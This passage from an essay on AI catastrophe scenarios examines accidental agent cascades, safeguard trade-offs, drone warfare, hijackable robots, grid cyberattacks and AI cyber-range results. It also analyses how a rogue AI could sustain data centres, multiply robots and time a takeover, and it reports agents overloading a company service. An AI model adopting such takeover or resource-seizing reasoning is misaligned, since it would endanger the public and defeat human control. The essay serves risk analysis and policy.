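
Nobody attacks anyone in this story, and every agent does the job its owner gave it. The essay presents it as fiction and invites experts to quibble with the details. The step from computers to electricity looks weak. Moving work from a cloud company's servers to a customer's own building shifts the demand for power without necessarily adding much to it, though a sudden shift could still strain a local network. Services come back after days of chaos and hundreds of deaths, so the story describes a severe disruption, some way short of a mass-casualty disaster.

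There are real examples of the mechanism. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped to push the Dow Jones index down by about 9% within minutes, and most of the loss disappeared soon afterwards. Prices began to recover after an exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Operators can't pause a power grid in the same way, because supply has to match demand at every moment. OpenAI's agents also caused a small accident before they reached Hugging Face. On 4 July 2026 they used one of OpenAI's internal services so heavily that it stopped working, which did not help them with their tasks.

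An accident can start easily, since it needs neither a misaligned AI nor an ambitious general. It is less likely to last than a deliberate attack, because confused AI agents don't hide from engineers or undo their repairs. An accident could still be disastrous if it destroyed equipment that takes years to replace, or if a government mistook it for an enemy attack and retaliated.

According to the essay, companies mostly sell protection against hostile or rogue agents because customers will pay for it, while no single customer has much reason to pay for the safety of the whole system. The essay recommends that governments fund research on such cascades and that AI companies publish tests of how their models behave when they interact with other companies' models. It also suggests an identification system for agents, similar to the internet addresses of computers, which would have helped the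 cloud companies in the story distinguish a paying customer from an attacker.

### Safeguards that pull against each other

Some precautions work whatever the origin of the attack, but others reduce one danger by increasing another.

| Safeguard | Against a misaligned AI | Against a human commander | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what each system and person can control | Helps | Helps | Helps |
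| Independent monitors who can stop a system | Helps | Helps, unless the commander can overrule them | Helps |
| AI that always obeys its commander | Helps, if the obedience is real | Makes it worse | Little effect |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Risky if its judgement is bad | Helps | Little effect |
| A single national AI project | May help by reducing the race | Makes it worse | Could help or harm |
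| Automatic shutdown | Helps | Depends on who controls it | Can make it worse |

Limiting what AI agents can access is the most reliable precaution because it doesn't depend on knowing why an agent would attack. An agent that can't reach a circuit breaker can't open it, whether it is hostile, following orders or making a mistake. Forethought applies the same idea to people, recommending that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. OpenAI's technical report adds that defenders should use several independent controls, since agents may find a gap in any one of them. Companies and armies keep relaxing these limits because they make work slower and less convenient.

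The hardest choice is how obedient to make a military robot. Forethought wants AI that follows the law and refuses to help with a coup. Such a robot has to judge whether an order is lawful, but people fear that a misaligned AI would act on its own judgement against its commander. It would be safer to let the robot refuse an order but do nothing else, so that it stops and waits when it is unsure. That would probably have been enough in Moscow in 1991, when Alpha's officers didn't need to fight the plotters. Armies will dislike this design, because an enemy who learned how to make their robots unsure could stop them in the middle of a battle.

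A single national project would have fewer sites to guard and no domestic rivals to race against, but a few people would control the most capable AI in the country. Forethought advises against centralisation unless other risks make it necessary, and prefers to share powerful systems among several independent groups. But sharing them gives thieves more places to steal from and a misaligned AI more places to escape from. Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty can't spread through the whole force. However, different suppliers' systems may react to one another in ways nobody has tested, as the agents do in the 2028 story.

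Automatic shutdown involves a similar conflict. OpenAI eventually wants systems that can stop severe misbehaviour without waiting for a human. The July attack illustrates the need for them, since hundreds of agents joined it within a few hours. But in the 2028 story, automatic defences cause much of the damage by treating customers as attackers. OpenAI loses little if it stops an experiment by mistake, whereas an automatic defence that disconnects power stations because of a false alarm could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent.

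## Whether machines could win a war and then keep themselves running

An AI could fight with weapons taken over from the military, hijacked civilian robots and vehicles, or newly built machines. If it won, it would also have to supply itself without people, starting with its own electricity.

### Ukraine's drones and the people behind them

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of what armed machines can do. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million with foreign help (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Most are FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles and crashes into the target. In November, РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* put this year's output of FPV drones at 8 to 9 million, which fits Zelensky's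 total. Ukraine makes far fewer drones that can reach deep into Russia, an average of 300 a day, or about 110,000 a year (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*, 2026).

Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that Ukraine is short of soldiers and that machines increasingly hold its front line. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots.

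But every one of those machines had a crew. People assemble the drones, drive them to the front, attach the warheads, swap the batteries and usually choose the target. AI mostly takes over at the end of the flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the drone to it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) describes AI that helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but says this AI can't yet fully replace the operator.

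Drones are becoming more autonomous. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes a race towards drones that select and attack targets without human intervention. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could already search for targets by itself using a small onboard Nvidia computer. Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

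Whether a person or a program picks each target matters greatly to the laws of war, but less to the question of takeover. A drone that can find its own targets is no use to a rogue agent until it has been unpacked and armed. An AI would need to control the orders, the software and the supply chain, or have crews that obey it. Zelensky's warning is more relevant to the armed scenario than the V2U is, because an AI that directs a battle gives orders to the crews as well as to the machines.

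### What governments allow

The United States is trying to adopt autonomous weapons faster. In June 2026 President Trump told the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). By July Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had put one manager in charge of the Pentagon's unmanned systems, offensive and defensive (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It should open on 1 October 2027 but still needs legislation, and a team called Project Agincourt will prepare for it (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Each service will also set up its own command under it (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

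Creating a new command doesn't guarantee that the military will get the robots it wants. Under an earlier programme, Replicator, the Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 and delivered hundreds. Vincent reports that it still faces severe technical and organisational bottlenecks in buying cheap drones.

American rules do not require a person to approve each strike. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not clearly define "appropriate". There is also no agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons". Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed this gap.

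A Senate committee tried to be more specific in June, in a draft described in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it off. The weapon would have to record how it chose its targets, and the Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses. AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, although it could still help to choose nuclear targets. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and it relies on a testing office whose budget the Pentagon has asked to cut by two-thirds.

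These rules would help against a handover of the kind *AI 2027* describes, but an off switch is useful only if commanders are willing to use it during a war, and no law can guarantee that.

China says less about its own forces. Its military doctrine calls for "intelligentised" warfare, and at a parade in September 2025 it showed uncrewed combat aircraft, submarines and ground robots. In United Nations talks it has supported a ban on autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover only weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started and that can learn to exceed what their makers expected. Hardly any general would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is probably the most useful promise the two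 countries have made on the subject.

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, and there won't be one soon. The 128 countries in the UN convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 and failed to authorise negotiations on a binding agreement. Every member must consent, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to them. The conference instead gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an "instrument", and put off deciding whether it would be binding. China could have blocked this compromise but didn't. Some countries objected even to the word "negotiate", so the delegates settled on "elaborate", the conference's president said in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots'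 pact* (2026).

### One software update away

Millions of civilian machines are much less well protected than military weapons. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper published after the extinction study, treats these machines as a threat because they could be turned against the people they serve. Household robots, delivery drones and driverless cars already operate in places that guards would keep an enemy out of. If many of them share a flaw, an attacker could use it to give them all new instructions. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, each machine might then work out how to carry out those instructions itself.

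The paper grades the threat by who is behind it. One criminal might use a hijacked robot to stalk or assault someone without being present. An organised group could run a campaign of terror. A hostile state or a misaligned AGI could start what the paper calls a robotics insurgency.

Its main example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked drones, vehicles and robots strike the hundreds of fuel tanks nearby, while driverless cars and locomotives block the roads and railways that emergency crews need. The attack endangers the million people who live or work in the area, damages much of the country's oil-refining capacity and disrupts a third of its container shipping. Afterwards nobody trusts robots, and repairs go slowly if robots have replaced many of the people who knew how to do them.

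That last point is the most original part of the example because it describes how automation could make a society worse at recovering. The attack itself would be a regional disaster, but two-thirds of container capacity and most of the country's refineries would still be working the next morning. Vermeer and colleagues also exclude robots that a state builds for war, so the paper covers only one source of an AI army.

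People often quote the paper's claim that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". The paper presents this as a possibility for the near future, and the claim is about both access and ability.

The claim about access is well founded. In 2015 researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2025 other researchers found a flaw in several robots from the Chinese company Unitree that would let an infected robot infect others over Bluetooth.

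Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that can move freely, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run an AGI. Very few of today's robots can even move freely and handle objects skilfully. The figures below for industrial robots come from the International Federation of Robotics, and those for humanoids come from the research firm Omdia.

| Machine | How many | What people still do |
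|---|---|---|
| Military drones | About 10 million a year in Ukraine alone (2026) | Build, arm and launch them, and usually pick the target |
| Industrial robots | About 4.7 million in use (2024) | Program, supply and repair them; most are bolted to the floor |
| Driverless taxis | About 2,500 at Waymo, the largest US operator (late 2025) | Charge, clean and repair them, and advise them remotely |
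| Humanoid robots | About 13,000 shipped (2025) | Supervise them closely, and often steer them by remote control |

The machines that exist in millions are therefore mostly fixed in place or built to explode. There are only about as many robots with legs and hands as there are people in a small town. Driverless cars can move, but they can't load their own cargo, and they cope badly with the conditions an attack would create. In December 2025, a substation fire blacked out much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars met so many dead traffic lights, and sent so many queries to the company's remote staff, that some stopped in the road and Waymo suspended its service.

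An attacker would also face many incompatible types of machine. Software that balances a Unitree robot can't drive a taxi or a forklift truck, and each manufacturer has its own update servers and its own keys for approving updates. A capable AI could learn to control many of them, but it would still have to break into each company. This protection weakens as fewer companies dominate the market. Vermeer and colleagues fear that Chinese firms will supply most of America's robots, and they propose limits on what robots can do and on how they receive updates. If one company sold 10 million capable humanoids, the claim about the software update would be almost literally true.

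### Batteries, warheads and jamming

Zachary Kallenborn argued in 2020 that a large armed drone swarm that chooses its own targets should count as a weapon of mass destruction, because it could kill thousands and can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Alexey Turchin's *Could Slaughterbots Wipe Out Humanity?* (2018) concluded that swarms alone were unlikely to cause human extinction but could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a new world war. Turchin thought drones would become a global catastrophic risk only if they cost less than a dollar each, defences lagged behind, armies adopted swarms as a strategic weapon against civilians, and all this happened before AGI arrived.

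At 10 million drones a year, Ukraine would need 800 years to make one for each person alive. A basic FPV drone costs about $400, so 8 billion of them would cost more than $3 trillion. One per person would not be enough, because most fail to reach their targets. In early 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, put the failure rate of Ukraine's FPV drones at 60% to 80%. The same researchers credited small drones with about two-thirds of Russia's equipment losses, so the drones are effective when used in large numbers.

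A large drone force needs a lot of supplies. If each warhead weighs a kilogram or two, 10 million drones need 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes of warheads, and somebody has to make the explosive, ship it and store it safely. The motors, magnets and batteries come largely from China. A typical FPV drone flies for less than half an hour and reaches 10 or 20 kilometres, so it has to start near its target. In June 2025 Ukraine solved this problem by hiding 117 drones in lorries and launching them beside Russian air bases, but the operation took more than a year to prepare and relied on human drivers. Ground robots also have short battery lives. Unitree's G1 humanoid runs for about two hours on a charge, although another Chinese company, UBTech, has built one that changes its own battery.

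Jamming is a weaker limit than it used to be, because a jammer can't cut off a drone that no longer needs a radio link. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) explains why AI guidance may make jamming less effective and discusses decoy targets as another defence.

Jamming pushes armies towards autonomous drones that ignore the radio. These drones are more dangerous in the wrong hands, but they are also very hard to hijack in flight. An AI that wanted an army's drones would have to tamper with them earlier, in the factory or during an update, or obtain lawful command of them.

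Defenders have cheap machines too. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost under $2,000 each. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries of drones of all types were almost 3.7 times as high as in the same period of 2025, which is a rise of almost 270%, not the 370% in the title. After more than four years and millions of drones, neither side has won the war. A rogue AI that had to fight a prepared army with similar equipment could expect a long war, during which its opponents would know the locations of the data centres it ran on.

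### What a data centre needs for a year

The data centres are the AI's weak point. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts, which is large but well below the biggest now under construction, could run about 70,000 H100 chips. The leading company in *AI 2027* would need about 35 such buildings at the start of the story.

In a year the data centre would use

100 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 876 gigawatt-hours,

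as much as about 80,000 American homes. If the grid fails, diesel generators start. They would burn roughly 650,000 litres a day, which is about 20 tanker lorries, and most sites store enough for a day or two. After that the data centre depends on drivers, refineries and open roads. Solar power would free it from deliveries, but it would need about 400 megawatts of panels, which would cover several square kilometres, and a very large battery for the nights.

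Cooling is nearly as urgent. The chips would overheat within minutes if the pumps and fans stopped, and a data centre cooled by evaporation can use more than a billion litres of water a year.

An AI that killed its technicians would lose its electricity and cooling long before it ran out of working chips. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 220 unexpected failures of chips and their memory in 54 days, a rate of about 9% of the chips per year. At that rate, 70,000 chips would have roughly 17 failures a day. Even if every failure were permanent and nobody replaced anything, 62% of the chips would still work after five years.

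The AI would eventually need new chips, which are harder to make than anything else it would need. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips. It prints them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and ASML relies on thousands of suppliers for parts. If either company lost its factories in the war, the AI would have only the chips it already had.

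An enemy can also attack the building, and a large data centre can't be hidden or moved. By October 2026 a third data centre belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, had shut down after a reported drone attack, according to the Kyiv Independent.

An AI that destroyed the grid or the workforce before it could run without them would soon stop working too. This is a strong objection to stories in which a machine wins by launching nuclear missiles, since the power stations and chip factories would burn along with the cities. The objection is weaker against an AI that waits until it can maintain itself, or one that needs much less than a data centre to run.

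### A robotic economy or a roof full of solar panels

Roko and *AI 2027* both have the AI wait until robots run the economy, because attacking people before then would disrupt its own supplies. It would have no reason to hide the robots, since companies would gladly buy machines that maintained data centres or worked in factories, and would help with whatever the machines couldn't yet do.

Other people think a small stock of robots and salvaged parts would be enough for an AI to keep itself running. In their scenario, a disease kills nearly everyone but leaves the cities standing. The AI keeps one server running on solar power and controls a few robots, which take parts from cars and warehouses to build more robots, clumsy ones at first. The number of robots keeps doubling. They don't need to copy the human economy, which aims for low costs at a huge scale. With no customers waiting, they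 could make chips with slower, simpler machines that no company would use.

An AI would need little power or equipment just to keep running. A strong model might need 20 chips, which draw about 30 kilowatts with their cooling. Around 750 square metres of solar panels, less than the area of a supermarket roof, would supply that on average, and the batteries of about seven electric cars would last through the night. The panels would work for 25 years or more, and abandoned data centres would hold spare chips.

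The plan could fail if the robots can't replace themselves. Let R be the average number of working robots that each robot builds before it breaks down for good. If R is below 1, the robots die out, however many there were at the start. If R is above 1, they can multiply, but a small group might still die out through bad luck. Suppose R is 1.2 and the number of working robots each one builds follows an independent Poisson distribution. A single robot's line then dies out about 69% of the time. With ten robots at the start, all the lines die out about 2% of the time, and with a thousand this essentially never happens.

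The size of the starting stock therefore matters much less than R, and nobody has shown that R could be above 1 for robots working alone with scrap. Each generation might be less precise than the last, because robots with worn hands would make less accurate parts. Today R is close to zero outside a factory. The nearest thing to a working example is the Japanese company Fanuc, which has used robots to build robots since 2001 and whose plant can run for weeks with nobody on the floor. But people and other companies supply the plant with motors, castings, chips and electricity, so the robots do only the final steps of their own reproduction.

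People also disagree about how many chips an AI would need to steer a robot as well as a person can move. If one is enough, salvaged chips would run a large workforce, but some people believe it takes thousands, in which case the AI would run out of chips before it had learned to make them. Progress in AI has mostly favoured the lower figure, since models of a given ability keep needing less computing power to run.

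An AI could also rely on human workers, as the Germans did in the occupied Netherlands. It would then need fewer robots, but there would still be people near its power supply.

On the whole, the case for waiting is better. An AI that relied on salvage would be betting its existence on an untested process that it couldn't practise without attracting attention. But the two accounts differ less than they seem, because every capable robot that people build makes salvage more promising. An AI might be able to attack well before robots ran the whole economy, once they could repair one another and the machines that make their parts. An AI that didn't care about its own survival would not have to wait.

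### How fast robots could multiply

The length of the wait would depend on how quickly factories can produce robots. Morgan Stanley predicted in 2025 that the world would have about a billion humanoids by 2050. Ignoring robots that wear out, reaching that number would require annual output to grow by about 50% a year from 13,000 in 2025.

*AI 2027* has a much faster schedule, with a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. Production would have to grow about 900-fold, from 13,000 a year in 2025 to 12 million a year, or nearly tenfold every year for three years.

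Countries at war have not grown an industry that fast for long. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 95,000 in 1944, doubling its output every year. Ukraine made roughly 2 million drones in 2024, so its present 10 million also means that output has slightly more than doubled each year. At that pace, humanoid production would reach a million a month around 2035. Both countries relied on human workers and managers, though, and *AI 2027* would say that a superintelligence could run the process far better.

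Forethought has estimated how fast robots and their factories could build more of themselves. It expects AI to begin by directing human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. It thinks that once robots had replaced those workers, the robots and their factories could double about once a year with present-day physical technology. Much later, very small machines might double in days or weeks. The yearly figure is a rough calculation, since no such economy exists, but it is close to the rate achieved in the wartime examples.

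There would be enough steel to build robots in large numbers, since the world makes about 90 million cars and trucks a year and one car weighs as much as 20 or more humanoid robots. The difficult parts are small ones, such as precision gears, motors and the rare-earth magnets inside the motors. When China restricted exports of those magnets in April 2025, Elon Musk said the restrictions had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot.

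If their number doubled every year, 10,000 robots would take about 17 years to become a billion. Sales would boom throughout that time if people were buying them. But if the machines were starting from scrap after a catastrophe, any human survivors would have 17 years to find the robots.

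## Whether software agents could cause a nationwide blackout and sustain it

Software agents could attack an electricity grid years before robots can maintain themselves. The grid is the obvious target for anyone trying to cripple a country, since water pumps, telephone networks, petrol stations and banks all need power. But societies can cope with a short blackout, and hackers have so far found blackouts much harder to sustain than to cause.

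### How a grid fails

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations must produce as much as customers use at every moment. Operators can see the balance in the grid's frequency, which is 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in North America. It drops when demand exceeds supply, because the generators slow down, and rises when supply exceeds demand. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how operators forecast demand minutes to days ahead so they can adjust supply and schedule reserves. If the reserves run out, automatic equipment disconnects some customers to keep the power on for the rest.

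Other automatic equipment protects the hardware by disconnecting a line or generator before an overload damages it. The load then moves to whatever is still connected, which can overload and disconnect in turn, causing a cascading failure. Suppose ten identical lines each carry 80 megawatts and can safely carry 100. If one disconnects, the other nine carry 89 each. If two do, the remaining eight carry exactly 100. A third failure leaves seven lines with 114 each, and they all disconnect. Operators normally leave enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any single large component, so a cascade usually needs several things to go wrong together.

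Large blackouts can happen without an attacker. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees while a software fault had disabled the control room's alarms, and 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. In April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds, though most customers had electricity again by the next morning.

The automatic disconnections that spread a blackout also tend to keep it short, because equipment that disconnects in time is undamaged and operators can switch it back on. An attacker who wants a long blackout must either destroy equipment despite its protection or knock the grid down again whenever operators restore it. By then the operators know they are under attack and can unplug the networks the attacker is using. A country's size can also help. The mainland United States has three main grids with only limited links between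 them, so a single cascade would not black out the whole country.

### A hundred million people for a week

GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that attackers would have to cut power to about 100 million people for about seven days to do $100 billion of damage. That would be roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as the worst cyberattack on a grid so far.

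GovAI's blackout, which would leave a hundred million people without power for seven days, amounts to 700 million person-days. Hackers cut off over 200,000 people in Ukraine in December 2015. If all of them were without power for six hours, that was 50,000 person-days, and GovAI's blackout would be 14,000 times as large. Some accounts of the Ukrainian attack count customers rather than people, and at two and a half people per customer, GovAI's blackout would be about 5,000 times as large. Keeping the same 100 million Americans without power for a year would multiply its person-days by 52.

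GovAI examined two routes to the $100 billion blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical grid equipment, or trigger a cascade and then sustain it. GovAI found no single technical obstacle that would block either route. The main limit was organisational, because attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a 2019 audit for Congress, found that American regulators had decided which companies must meet the full set of grid security standards without assessing the risk of a coordinated attack on widely scattered targets.

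The finding matters to AI companies because many of them set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards. GovAI thinks the $100 billion attack would make a poor threshold, because a model that let less skilled hackers carry it out would probably already pose worse dangers in other fields. It is also unclear how much a better model would add to the risk from the most capable states, which may be able to carry out the attack without AI and seem to hold back outside a war because they fear retaliation or escalation. GovAI considers a $10 billion attack qualitatively easier and a more useful threshold.

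GovAI's figures suggest that doing $10 billion of damage would be easier than causing a sustained nationwide blackout. They imply damage of about $143 per person for each day without power, so $10 billion corresponds to, for example, 70 million people losing power for one day. The 2003 blackout, which trees and a software fault caused by accident, affected 50 million people for about a day. At the same rate, its damage would come to about $7 billion, and contemporary estimates of its cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. An attacker could therefore do roughly $10 billion of damage by causing a somewhat larger blackout, without having to sustain it.

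The threat of retaliation is a good reason to think that China or Russia will not black out America in peacetime, but it would not deter a rogue agent, which has no cities to lose, and it does not prevent accidents. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, raised the possibility that a state already inside an enemy's food or water systems could cause an outage by losing control of its AI agent. The seven former officials and security experts whom Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expects a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because it would make no sense to use up one's best weapons on everything at once. His argument, like the one about retaliation, assumes that the attacker is a rational state.

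### Estimates of cost and risk

In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge estimated the cost of a hypothetical attack that left 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, without power. They put the loss at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, as Insurance Journal reported. That is well over GovAI's figure for a similar number of people, partly because Lloyd's counted several years of knock-on losses. The think tank CFR points out that the attackers in this scenario caused a widespread blackout by disabling only 10% of the generators they targeted.

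Bauer, Pileggi and Sekar argue in *Securing the Grid* that estimates of the threats to the grid differ widely because they rely on inconsistent models of what an attacker can do. They want researchers to agree on standard models, which would at least make the estimates comparable.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made the most systematic attempt so far to put numbers on what AI adds. The team, led by the research group SaferAI, modelled nine types of cyberattack, including disruption of electricity for about 500,000 customers and for about a million. In each model,

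expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is itself a product of conditional probabilities, one for each step of the attack. The team then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular hacking problems. Because the factors multiply, expected damage would be about five times as high if AI raised all four factors by 50%.

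In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. For the large infrastructure attack, the estimates were based on the assumption that existing AI could not yet help much with sophisticated break-ins, but that a model able to solve every problem in the two test sets probably could. More attackers would then go after large targets, although the number of successful attacks on small targets would grow faster.

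These results deserve little weight as forecasts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Nine human experts estimated the effects for only one model, a ransomware attack on a small business. For the others, including both grid models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates by playing five different security experts, and one human looked for implausible answers. Where the two methods could be compared, Claude's probabilities were close to the humans', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The grid figures may therefore be too low. They are also out of date, since their "state of the art" was an AI that could do 55% of the tasks in one test set and 12.5% in the other.

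### What hackers have switched off

Attacks on physical systems go back more than fifteen years, and they have been small.

| Attack | What it did | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, around 2009–10 | Broke about 1,000 uranium centrifuges | Enrichment continued on other machines |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Cut power to over 200,000 people | One to six hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Cut about a fifth of the city's power | About an hour |
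| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Shut down a petrochemical plant | Temporary |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, 2021 | Led the company to stop its main fuel pipeline | About six days |
| Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | Cut heating to about 600 apartment blocks | Almost two days |
| Bremanger, Norway, April 2025 | Opened a valve at a dam | About four hours, without damage |
| Poland, December 2025 | Stopped a turbine and cut communications with wind and solar farms | Brief, with no loss of power or heat to customers |

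In the longest of these interruptions to a public service, criminals locked Colonial's business computers but did not attack its industrial equipment, and the company shut the pipeline itself as a precaution. An attacker might therefore prolong a blackout by making operators afraid to switch equipment back on, which would take less skill than destroying a transformer. The fear would fade as engineers checked their equipment, but the checks might take days.

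Johansmeyer (2025) argues in *Lights Out*, using hurricanes as a comparison, that a large attack on the grid would be extremely difficult to carry out. The blackouts that hackers have caused were less severe and easier to fix than people had feared. McDonnell (2026) reported in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026. But a senior energy official warned that the grid offers more places to attack as it expands to supply AI.

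No cyberattack on record has cut off a city's power for even a day. Past attacks are a weak guide to the worst case, though, because the states with the most skill have had little reason to attack. A country with hidden access to an enemy's grid will save it for a war.

### Poland and Caracas

The attack on Poland on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national team that handles computer emergencies, compares the attack to arson. The attackers damaged equipment that connects the farms to the grid operator, so the operator could no longer control the farms remotely, but they kept generating electricity. At the heat plant, the attackers had spent a long time inside the network and stolen sensitive information, but ordinary security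 software blocked them when they tried to destroy the plant's data.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed in August that the attackers had also stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. Its operators reacted quickly and nobody lost heating, but the Polish government's statement in January that there had been no blackout "or other negative consequences" was not quite true. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in, and the weakness they found is common in Poland and probably abroad.

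The episode supports both sides. The attackers were able to coordinate an assault on dozens of sites in one day, which is at the lower end of the range GovAI describes, but they caused no outage for customers. As the government's statement illustrates, utilities and officials rarely publish everything, so the record may leave out attacks that came closer to succeeding.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska linked the attack to a group that Western companies call Berserk Bear or Static Tundra, which has ties to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed it with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

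Five days later, parts of Caracas lost power as American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said the lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) quotes former officials and experts who thought the blackout looked like the work of military hackers, and notes that Venezuela's grid is exceptionally fragile.

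The evidence that hacking alone caused the Caracas blackout is poor. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos of at least three substations with bullet holes, burning equipment and oil leaks. Experts who watched them thought this damage could explain the outages by itself. The Pentagon has not confirmed that hacking caused the outages. A Venezuelan engineer also disputed that the blackout was widespread, and said the affected areas lost power for a couple of hours. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says a cyber effect is possible but more likely supported other weapons than worked alone.

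If American hackers did take part, then even one of the world's best-equipped attackers, facing a neglected grid, may have needed to shoot up the substations as well to keep the power off for two hours. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CyberScoop that a cyberattack "is reversible, so it's temporary". Earl Shockley, a former grid engineer, suggested that the physical damage would have stopped Venezuela from restoring power quickly.

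### What AI can do on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into and take over. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on industrial control systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The others in the table simulate company networks.

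| Reported | Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

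The April failure on Cooling Tower is little evidence of how well the model can attack industrial equipment, because, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that lead to that equipment. Within about a month, a newer version of the same model had completed the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* cites this to show that large improvements can come without a new model release. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could do was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster trend.

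The early ranges were small and undefended, and the model began with access to the network. Zero Energy is harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the range has stronger security and its designers planted no route through it, so the models had to find their own. Both Astra models solved it every time they completed a run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

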